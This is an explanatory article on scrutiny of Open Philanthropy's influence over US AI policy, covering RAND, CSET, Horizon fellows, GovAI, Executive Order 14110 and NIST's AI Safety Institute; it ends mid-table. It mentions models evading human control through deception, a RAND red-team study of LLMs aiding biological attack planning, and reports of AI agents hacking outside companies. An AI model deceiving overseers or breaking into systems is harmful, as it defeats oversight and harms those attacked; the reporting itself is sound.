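# Congressional and press scrutiny of Open Philanthropy's influence on US compute and AI security policy

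## The foundation, its grantees and the policies in dispute

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaking organisation and one of the main private funders of work on the risks of artificial intelligence. In 2023 and 2024, reporters and members of Congress questioned its influence over US AI policy. It funded think tanks that advised the government and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in federal agencies, congressional offices and research institutes. The dispute centred on President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, especially its requirement that companies report their most powerful models and largest computing centres to the government. Critics suspected that one donor's priorities had shaped federal rules. The foundation's grantees said they supplied technical knowledge that the government was short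 of.

### Open Philanthropy and its money

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff choose causes and recommend grants, and in the years at issue most of the money came from Good Ventures. According to a press release from Coefficient Giving (2025), as the organization is now called, its giving since 2014 totals more than $4 billion, and other donors provided a little over $100 million in 2024. It said it changed its name because of its growing work with those donors. Moskovitz was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, so some critics alleged a financial motive as well as an ideological one.

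The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. It chooses causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money the problem already attracts, and how much more money could achieve. That method has led it to work on malaria vaccines, lead poisoning and farm animal welfare. It has also led the foundation, like many effective altruists, to prioritize catastrophic risks from AI, such as the possibility that advanced systems could help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control. Many people in AI policy would put discrimination, fraud or lost jobs first, and part of the later dispute was about which of these dangers the government should prioritize.

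The foundation's general argument for funding policy work is that competition gives AI companies too little reason to invest in safety, a point it restated when it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. A company benefits quickly from a more capable model, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall largely on other people. On this view, government can correct for that if officials understand the technology. Open Philanthropy never hid its aim of influencing policy. When it announced its own fellowship programme, it said it believed that US government policy would shape the path AI took, and that it wanted to help people who shared its concerns gain experience of policy work.

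The foundation was initially more cautious about regulation than its critics' accounts might suggest. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the public write-up of a January 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy warned that heavy government involvement in AI, "and especially regulation", could be premature and might do harm. It listed among the grant's risks that a new think tank might bring on such regulation too early. That was nearly four years before ChatGPT, and it is weak evidence of what the foundation wanted by 2023.

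### RAND, CSET and the Horizon Institute

The RAND Corporation is a large nonprofit research organisation that has long worked for federal agencies, and one of its divisions runs an analysis centre for the Department of Homeland Security. Its president and chief executive, Jason Matheny, earlier directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. RAND's dealings with the foundation's donors go back to 2014, when Good Ventures gave it $103,000 for a report on marijuana legalisation in Vermont. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* describes the grant at length.

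The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that studies how new technologies, especially AI, affect national security. Open Philanthropy funded its launch with $55 million over five years from January 2019, and Matheny was its founding director. Two more grants for general support followed in 2021, $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August, for a total of $101.92 million. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives $97 million for the same years and does not explain the difference. By either figure, CSET depended on Open Philanthropy for nearly all of its budget, as the newspaper reported.

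The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that trains specialists in AI and biosecurity and places them in the federal government or think tanks for a fixed term. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* describes its purpose as bridging a talent gap between technical experts and the government. Its fellows' salaries come from outside the offices they serve, which itself became a subject of dispute. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $11.8 million in general support from Good Ventures in 2023; the next largest gift listed for that year is $125,000. Open Philanthropy had also run its own technology policy fellowship and recommended about $2.9 million for the 2022 cohort, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*.

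Matheny connects CSET, RAND and Horizon. He left CSET for senior posts in the Biden White House, which he held between March 2021 and June 2022, and then took over RAND. Cruz said in September 2024 that Matheny was on Horizon's board, while the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that he sat on an advisory board "at one point". The foundation wrote in 2019 that his leadership contributed substantially to the case for funding CSET, and that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

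### The gifts to RAND

The gifts that drew most attention date from 2023. In April, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million, "to be spent at RAND President Jason Matheny's discretion". Matheny used it to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund on emerging technology and security. In October, the month Biden signed the order, Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $10.5 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists four uses for the October gift: the training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies. Luke Muehlhauser recommended both gifts. He led the foundation's AI governance grantmaking and had also investigated the first CSET grant.

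Four more gifts followed after the first press reports, each again at Matheny's discretion:

- $2.5 million in April 2024, for the training programme and the research fund, a date that comes from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*;
- $5 million in July 2024, which Matheny divided among several initiatives;
- $6 million in August 2024 for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, in the listing of Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*;
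- $2.5 million in May 2025, for the same four uses as the gift of October 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

The six gifts come to $32 million. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $14 million for biosecurity, which it counts under a different programme.

The grant pages show that the foundation trusted Matheny's judgement enough to let him choose how to allocate the money. The uses listed are his choices, so the pages do not show that the foundation commissioned a particular study or a draft of any rule.

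Press accounts usually put the foundation's support for RAND at about $15 million, while Cruz put it at $16 million. His figure is the sum of two grants, $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10.5 million in October 2023. His September 2024 letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, cites the pages for both grants in a footnote. The lower figure is probably the same sum rounded down, though that is an inference. Neither figure includes the 2024 gifts, and Cruz's also leaves out the biosecurity money. Cruz described the $16 million as funding for work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", which is the name of the foundation's programme. Some of it went to a graduate school and to research on China.

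### Compute and the executive order

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model, measured in arithmetic operations. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and for the largest models it takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A government that wants to know who is building powerful AI has three reasons to track compute. Models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. The chips sit in large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide, so a rule about compute affects a few companies and not most people who use AI.

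Compute is still a proxy for a model's ability. As methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold (the amount above which a rule applies) misses more of the models it was meant to cover. A threshold also does not account for what a model is for or how carefully its developers have tested it.

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, went well beyond compute. It set out eight principles for federal policy, including competition, support for workers, civil rights and privacy, and gave agencies more than a hundred tasks. The dispute is over section 4, on safety and security. Section 3 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health,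 or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's three examples of such risks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

The order told the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting requirements within 90 days, under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies that were developing these models, or intended to, had to report

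- their training activities and the security measures around them;
- who owned the model's weights (the parameters that make up the trained model) and how the owner protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave.

Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Interim thresholds, such as 10^26 operations for training a model, applied until the Commerce Department set its own. A further provision required the department to propose rules making US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

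Section 4.2 required companies to inform the government, but it did not require them to get permission before training or releasing a model. That would have been licensing, a far heavier form of control. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### NIST and the AI Safety Institute

The order assigned much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely, start work on benchmarks for testing dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and write procedures for red-team tests. The guidelines were meant to promote consensus standards in industry, but companies also had to report the results of tests based on NIST's guidance to the government. People who advised NIST on testing therefore had some influence over what the government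 would learn about the models.

NIST announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to take on this kind of work. Accounts of its origin differ slightly. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, says the executive order established the institute, but the order's section on NIST's tasks does not mention one. *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Rep. Haley Stevens's office, attributes the announcement to NIST. The institute was to develop technical guidance on the risks of AI and fund research by outside organisations. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

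### How the scrutiny unfolded

RAND and CSET were familiar to Congress before the scrutiny began. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, lists Matheny and CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, among the witnesses at a House Science Committee hearing on AI in June 2023. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, led that hearing and, six months later, the committee's letter to NIST.

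Two Politico articles set off much of what followed. Cruz's letters give their titles and dates in footnotes, with the October article cited in a letter to the National Science Foundation that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. This account relies on other people's descriptions of what the articles said. The Daily Caller News Foundation summarised the October article as reporting that Open Philanthropy was financing the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. According to Cruz, the December article was about RAND's part in drafting the executive order. It came out a day or two after the House letter, so it cannot have prompted that letter, and the release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office mentions neither RAND nor Open Philanthropy.

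Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee while Democrats held the majority, so he could request documents but could not compel anyone to produce them on his own authority. He first wrote to four agencies. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported the letters on 9 July, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* quotes them at length. His last letter concerned the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, and the committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) made it public in December. GovAI was also one of the foundation's grantees. Good Ventures records $2.5 million for it in October 2024, a month before Cruz wrote the letter.

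| Date | Who acted | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2023 | Politico | Open Philanthropy's funding of AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks |
| 14 December 2023 | Six House Science Committee leaders, three from each party, to NIST | How NIST would choose and check outside AI safety research; request for a briefing |
| 15 or 16 December 2023 | Politico | RAND's part in drafting Executive Order 14110 |
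| July 2024 | Cruz to the Commerce and Transportation Departments, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Trade Commission | AI staff on outside salaries; answers due 15 July |
| 13 September 2024 | Cruz to RAND | RAND's role in the order, its staff and its federal funding; answers due 27 September |
| November 2024 | Cruz to Attorney General Merrick Garland | Whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent |

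## The critics' case that one funder had too much influence

On 13 October 2023, Politico described where Open Philanthropy's funding had placed people. Four days later, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) gave a long summary of the article in Fortune's AI newsletter. According to that summary, Open Philanthropy funded AI fellows in the offices of the senators most involved in AI regulation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading the Senate's work on the issue with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed a licensing scheme for AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows had gone to think tanks, the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and the House Science and Senate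 Commerce Committees.

Lazzaro described all of these posts as current, but the Daily Caller News Foundation wrote of "current and former" fellows at the agencies and committees. It is therefore unclear how many were serving at once.

Politico complained, in a sentence Lazzaro quotes, that the fellows had close ties to a network "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks". Critics feared that this would draw Congress away from rules that would bind tech companies sooner. Lazzaro also wrote that the foundation was "covertly" wielding influence, and noted that five large tech companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is almost six times what Good Ventures gave Horizon the following year, but fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to ask for meetings.

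### Present harms and large companies

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Politico two objections, which The New American, a right-wing magazine, reproduced. The magazine's figures are unreliable. It lists one Open Philanthropy grant, to the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as $5.2 billion, more than the foundation had given to all causes in its history. The magazine's direct quotations are safer to use than its paraphrases.

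Raji's first objection was that the fear of extinction was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She wanted lawmakers to work on privacy, misinformation and copyright. The argument depends on lawmakers' time being scarce. Few people in a congressional office understand AI, and Congress passes few laws on any subject, so work on a hypothetical catastrophe leaves less time to help victims of faulty facial recognition.

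Other critics made the same case without mentioning Open Philanthropy. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) appeared on the website of fast.ai, an AI teaching and research group, after prominent researchers and executives signed a statement calling extinction risk a global priority. It granted that a future system might go rogue, but argued that other risks were as important and far more urgent because a reckless or malicious person using AI could do the same damage much earlier. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that executives like OpenAI's Sam Altman "position accountability right out into the future". The AI Now Institute's *Sam Altman Sells Superintelligent Sunshine as Protestors Call for AGI Pause* lists what she would rather discuss, including faulty predictive policing and racially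 biased facial recognition. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* added that work on such documented harms would also reduce the larger danger.

Brauner and Chan answered in TIME (*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, 2023) that AI's present and future harms have common root causes and that governments should tackle them together. They compared AI policy to climate policy, which has to deal with air pollution now and worse weather later.

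Executive Order 14110 is some evidence against the critics. Its principles covered workers, civil rights and privacy as well as security, so catastrophic risk had not displaced every other issue. But the order doesn't show how Senate offices divided their time, which was what worried Politico's sources. The critics' argument that other harms are more urgent has since weakened. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) put other harms first and cited evidence that AI progress was slowing. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, September 2026) reported a spate of episodes in which AI agents had hacked outside companies.

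Raji also objected to licensing. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, were developing a framework that would require companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI. Raji said only some companies could cope with that, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". A licence application takes lawyers, tests and months of delay, which a company with billions in revenue can bear more easily than a start-up can. The objection applies less directly to the executive order, which required only reports.

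The New American went further and attributed to Raji the claim that Open Philanthropy wanted licensing *because* it would protect firms in its network. The remarks it quotes from her describe what licensing would do and do not mention a motive.

### The watchdog's objection

Tim Stretton directs the congressional oversight initiative at the Project On Government Oversight, a nonprofit watchdog. According to The New American's summary of his remarks to Politico, he said that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on topics where their backers could conceivably gain. His objection did not depend on any view about AI.

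This rule is based on a fellow's position, so nobody has to show that the fellow did anything wrong, just as a judge should not hear a case involving a relative. Applied strictly, it would bar many ordinary science and health fellowships along with Horizon's, because foundations seldom pay for specialists in subjects they have no opinion on.

Stretton described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress", which conflates a policy interest with a commercial one. Open Philanthropy had a policy interest in AI, but calling it the industry assumes that its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic were a commercial interest, which requires separate evidence.

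The Washington Examiner later gave examples of what Stretton had in mind. Many effective altruists support export controls on advanced chips to China. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee whose work included "supporting export controls", and another who researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both then received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican whose office had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying top chips. His staff did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. These examples are good evidence that fellows worked on matters their funder cared about, but not that they changed the outcome.

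### Senator Cruz and the foreign-agent inquiry

Republicans were suspicious for different reasons. Moskovitz and Tuna had given overwhelmingly to Democrats, according to campaign finance data cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, and the fellows were helping a Democratic administration regulate an American industry. In July 2024 letters to four agencies, Ted Cruz treated the outside salaries as a way for "Big Tech" to influence its own regulation. In November he also charged that AI safety rules would restrict speech and slow innovation.

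Senator Ted Cruz's letter of 21 November 2024 to Attorney General Merrick Garland, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, contains the fullest version of the argument that AI safety standards threaten free speech. Cruz wrote that advocates of AI safety count disinformation and bias among the risks, and that standards against those risks would let officials decide which code and which AI-generated material to allow. He cited NIST guidance on "mis- and disinformation or hate speech" as an example, and compared it to what he regarded as government censorship during the 2020 election and the pandemic. On innovation, he argued that European-style rules would put the United States behind China.

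The letter's main subject was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the British nonprofit that Open Philanthropy also funded. Cruz wanted to know whether it had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which makes people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal register with the Justice Department. He offered evidence on two points:

- **GovAI was foreign.** Most of its officers and directors were foreign citizens, its director lived in Britain, and its American branch was a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office.
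- **It did political work.** It had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied in Washington, and it was about to co-host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Draft NIST guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models cited it several times.

The act exempts academic work, but Cruz argued that the exemption covers only people who do nothing else.

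Cruz was much weaker on who GovAI was supposed to be working for. The passages he quoted cover an agent whom a foreign principal directs or controls, or whose activities it finances in major part. He named no foreign body that did either, and came closest when he mentioned "research collaborations" with the British institute. At one point he called GovAI itself the principal, in which case the duty to register would fall on whoever acted for it in America. He did not mention Open Philanthropy, despite its recent grant to GovAI. A critic who thinks that money brings control has to count this American foundation among GovAI's funders, which does not help to show that GovAI was serving a foreign government.

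Cruz asked for registration records and correspondence by 12 December. GovAI told FedScoop (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*) that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. The Justice Department did not immediately comment. Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee in January 2025, under a president of his own party, but neither he nor the department appears to have announced any outcome.

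### Where the critics disagree

These critics are only loosely allied. Raji wanted the government to do more about misinformation, while Cruz thought rules on misinformation were a route to censorship. He complained that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Raji's side complained that people in this network paid too little attention to such harms. If Cruz was right about GovAI's priorities, the crowding-out argument does not fit GovAI very well.

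The critics also disagree about the movement's politics. A year before Politico's article, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) called it a "conservative project" that concentrates decisions among a few technocrats. Horizon placed fellows in both parties' congressional offices, with nine in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones by the Washington Examiner's count. The critics come closest to agreeing on licensing, which Raji and the Republicans both saw as favoring large companies, but Raji wanted different regulation and Cruz wanted less.

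### The argument step by step

Underneath these disputes is a general argument that most of the critics could accept:

1. A single donor provides much of the money for work on catastrophic AI risk.
2. The people and groups it funds tend to share its view of what matters.
3. Some of them work beside officials who are deciding what to do about AI.
4. Outsiders often cannot tell who is paying for the advice.

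If all of this is true, the government will probably give the donor's priorities more weight than it otherwise would, and the public will have little chance to object.

The critics' best-supported claim is about money. CSET and Horizon both relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes research in which the critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a few donors and named Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* puts the 2025 giving of six grantmakers close to effective altruism at $1.25 billion, which includes giving outside AI.

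Shared belief is harder to establish. Critics often point to longtermism, and many effective altruists hold some version of it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines longtermism as the idea that far-future effects, such as a change in the chance of extinction, should outweigh present concerns like building a hospital. But a person can worry about an AI-assisted bioweapon in the next five years without being a longtermist. A source close to Horizon also told the Washington Examiner that its fellows' views varied widely. Some had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

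The placements are not in dispute. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* describes posts of one or two years in Senate offices, committees, federal departments and think tanks. Critics infer that the fellows had influence, which is reasonable where an office has nobody else who understands the subject. But this does not show that any particular decision would have gone differently without them.

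Lazzaro's word "covertly" is too strong, because Politico found the Blumenthal fellow's history at OpenAI in a biography on Horizon's website, and Open Philanthropy publishes its grants. A fairer complaint is that a lobbyist or voter dealing with a Senate office would not know to check either source.

None of the four steps requires bad faith. Sincere people hired by a sincere donor could produce the whole effect, and it would be harder to notice because there would be no secret instruction for a reporter to find. Stretton's conflict-of-interest rule does not require bad faith either, but other versions of the charge do. They allege that the foundation promoted fear to benefit companies it had ties to, that it deliberately hid its role, or that its grantees were carrying out a common plan. Grant records and job titles cannot prove these claims because they are about intention.

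### The Trump administration takes up the charge

The claims about intention became more prominent after Donald Trump returned to office. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on Weiss-Blatt's research and on polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Sacks attributed the gap to "propaganda money". The poll cannot support that conclusion, because the two countries differ in many ways besides what American foundations spend.

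An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected that most people feared immediate harms from AI, such as cheating, bias and job loss, not the ones the billionaires talked about.

The Trump administration joined the attacks in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary Emil Michael attributed the push for AI safety to a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that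 the administration justified its attacks by saying this worldview would make America fall behind China. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy in a social media campaign.

A week later Curi and Caputo obtained a memo circulating in the White House. In it, a Trump political adviser who did not work there wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline." The adviser also placed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the foundation of the movement, though Amodei denies belonging to it.

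The charge had changed since 2023. The critics in Politico's coverage were worried about access, because a donor's people were working next to those who wrote the rules. By 2026 the officials making the accusation controlled the executive branch, and their complaint was about public opinion and ideology. Anthropic had replaced the foundation as the main target. In the conservative press, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) tied groups that warn about AI to the company's allies. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated" effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

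Critics on the left were also hostile to effective altruism, but they did not side with the White House. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, mocked the administration's "unceasing hostility to both effectiveness and altruism" while describing the movement as a justification for oligarchy. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, applied the old argument about concentrated money to Anthropic's planned share sale, warning that it would bring the movement billions of dollars more.

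The main answer to the administration is that attacking effective altruists distracts from a worry that most Americans now share. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Sacks could reply that the funding had spread this worry. But in the same month Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all called for a slowdown, and the public had also seen news of AI agents breaking into companies. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reported that House members from both parties wrote to their leaders about "warning shots". Adelstein's point about ordinary fears has also lost some force, now that so many people say they fear extinction.

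Broad concern about AI in 2026 is good evidence against the claim that only a funded clique believes it is dangerous. But it has little bearing on the 2023 complaint, which was about who had access to officials before most of the public had an opinion.

Republicans in Congress will have less power to pursue either charge from 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and the power to subpoena. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries Democrats say they will open, including inquiries into the White House's own ties to the tech industry.

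## The House Science Committee's objections to NIST's research awards

On 14 December 2023, three Republican and three Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee sent a letter to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. The Republicans were Frank Lucas, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte, and the Democrats were Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee. They praised NIST's work on AI but objected to how it seemed to be choosing outside researchers to fund. They also doubted that much AI safety research was good enough to deserve federal money.

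The complaint about how NIST selected recipients is separate from the complaint about research quality, since a fair competition can still fund bad research. The members did not name RAND as the recipient of any award and mentioned it only in a footnote, which cited one of its studies of AI and biological attacks. They did not mention Open Philanthropy.

### Awards without a competition

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) planned to pay outside organisations for research. The members wrote that they could find no public information about how it would choose recipients: "no notice of funding opportunity, announced competition, or public posting" (quoted in Riotta, 2023, *Lawmakers Push NIST for Transparency in AI Research Funding*). By the members' account, NIST did not mention the awards at its listening session on 17 November or its briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

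The members also complained that the process "differs significantly" from what NIST had told organisations interested in joining AISI's consortium. Those organisations were to sign cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory and a partner share staff, equipment and data but the laboratory does not pay the partner. NIST had openly invited letters of interest and was accepting them until 15 January 2024. If the members were right, NIST had no visible process for the groups it meant to pay, even though it was running an open one for groups that would work without federal money.

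Federal grants normally work differently. Congress decides by statute who receives some of them, and agencies choose the recipients of the rest, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* calls competitive or discretionary grants. For these, the agency publishes a notice stating what research it wants, who may apply and how reviewers will judge the proposals. Reviewers score the applications against those criteria, and programme staff record the reasons for the choice. *FAS Comment RE*, the federation's response to a grants rule proposed in 2026, describes the result as a "documented, challengeable record". Such a record would let a losing applicant or a congressional committee check whether the agency had followed its own criteria.

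NIST already knew how to solicit applications for research grants. Its 66-page call, *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs* (2023), came out eight months before the committee's letter, and the agency issued a new edition in March 2024.

Agencies can sometimes award grants without competition. In the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act, Congress told agencies to "encourage" competition for grants, which is weaker than its instruction to "maximize" competition for contracts. Officials can justify dealing with a single organisation if no other can do the work or if the need is too urgent to wait, and they normally have to put their reasons in writing.

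NIST had some case for urgency, because a competition could have used up much of the 270 days it had for its guidelines. It had a weaker case that only RAND could do the work, since 18 of the 45 people who played the attackers in RAND's own study of biological attacks came from another organisation, Gryphon Scientific. NIST does not appear to have offered either justification in public.

### Was RAND the intended recipient?

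The idea that the letter was about RAND comes from the press. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) acknowledged that the members had not named RAND as a recipient, but inferred from the footnote that they had it in mind. It also passed on reports that AISI had engaged two outside groups, but was unsure whether RAND was among them, writing "if RAND is one of the two organizations".

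Politico also covered the letter. Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million*, a repost of a VentureBeat article, quotes Politico as reporting that the members "chastised the agency for a lack of transparency" over its planned grants, which matches the letter. The claim that NIST planned an award to RAND is weaker, since it rests on second-hand accounts of press reports, but the complaint about process would stand even if that claim were false.

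DailyAI also accused RAND of "unsubtle AI fearmongering" and attributed it to Open Philanthropy's grants. Within a month, RAND published results that can be used to test this claim about its research.

### The complaint about quality

The members thought the field's standards were low. They wrote that its findings were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by expert criticism and revision, in a passage that Rep. Valerie Foushee's office quoted in its press release. They also said that researchers disagreed about what AI safety covered and how to define its terms.

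In the harshest sentence of its letter, the committee accused organisations of asserting "speculative benefits or risks" without evidence, producing research that others could not reproduce, and hiding behind secrecy. It also accused them of citing work that had not gone through robust review, such as academic peer review, and of using tests that lacked construct validity, meaning that the tests did not measure what they were supposed to measure. A multiple-choice chemistry exam, for example, may be a poor measure of whether someone can run a laboratory.

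By referring to "benefits", the members were criticising people who exaggerated what AI could do for the world as well as those who warned of catastrophe. In *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*, Nextgov interpreted the complaint about secrecy as being about *corporate* secrecy, which would apply more to AI companies than to think tanks. According to a Wired article that AIPressRoom reposted, some experts who had spent years developing ways to probe AI systems shared the members' concerns.

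They also wrote that developing good tests for successive generations of language models "could itself take years", even before anyone considered how people would use the models. This was hard to reconcile with the president's deadline. NIST could meet it with provisional guidance, but provisional tests might lack construct validity.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

One of the disputes behind the letter concerned "emergent" abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the term for abilities that are absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities can appear this way, a developer could train a somewhat larger model and find that it has dangerous abilities they did not expect.

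Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten parts, and a model gets each part right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's score will be *p*¹⁰. A model that improves from 80% to 90% on each part goes from 11% to 35% on whole answers, and at 99% it reaches 90%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps disappeared.

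This supports the members on one point, because the choice of measure can create a finding that looks like a fact about the model. But it is a poor example of a field that avoids criticism. Both papers went through peer review, and the later one was a detailed expert challenge to the earlier one, which the members said was missing.

The criticism doesn't remove the worry either. Someone who needs all ten steps to be right gets little from a model that manages eight, so the all-or-nothing score may be the relevant one for that person. A testing body would want both that score and partial-credit measures, which are more useful for forecasting because they can show progress before the whole task becomes possible.

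### RAND's study of biological attacks

The RAND study that the members cited examined whether language models could help people without state backing plan a biological attack. RAND published a preliminary version on 16 October 2023, two weeks before the executive order. Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* summarizes RAND's page as reporting that the models did not produce explicit instructions for making a weapon but did offer guidance that could help in planning an attack. RAND told its newsletter readers at the time that it "remains to be seen" whether this was worse than what anyone could already find online.

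The preliminary version of RAND's report did not establish whether chatbots would help an attacker more than a search engine would. A troubling answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of danger if a search engine gives the same one, so the committee members had some reason to be unimpressed in December. DailyAI reported the finding that models could assist an attack but left out RAND's caveat.

The full results came out in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which compared people who had a language model with people who did not. Twelve teams of three played malicious groups in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and another called LLM B. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of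 work per person. Nobody did any laboratory work.

Four experts in biology and four in security then scored each plan from 1 to 9 on both biological and operational feasibility, discussed their disagreements over two days, and scored the plans again. The researchers multiplied the two scores and took the square root to get the plan's "viability". This penalises plans with uneven scores. A plan with two scores of 3 gets a 3, while one with a 5 and a 1 gets only 2.2, although both pairs average 3.

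| What the teams could use | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
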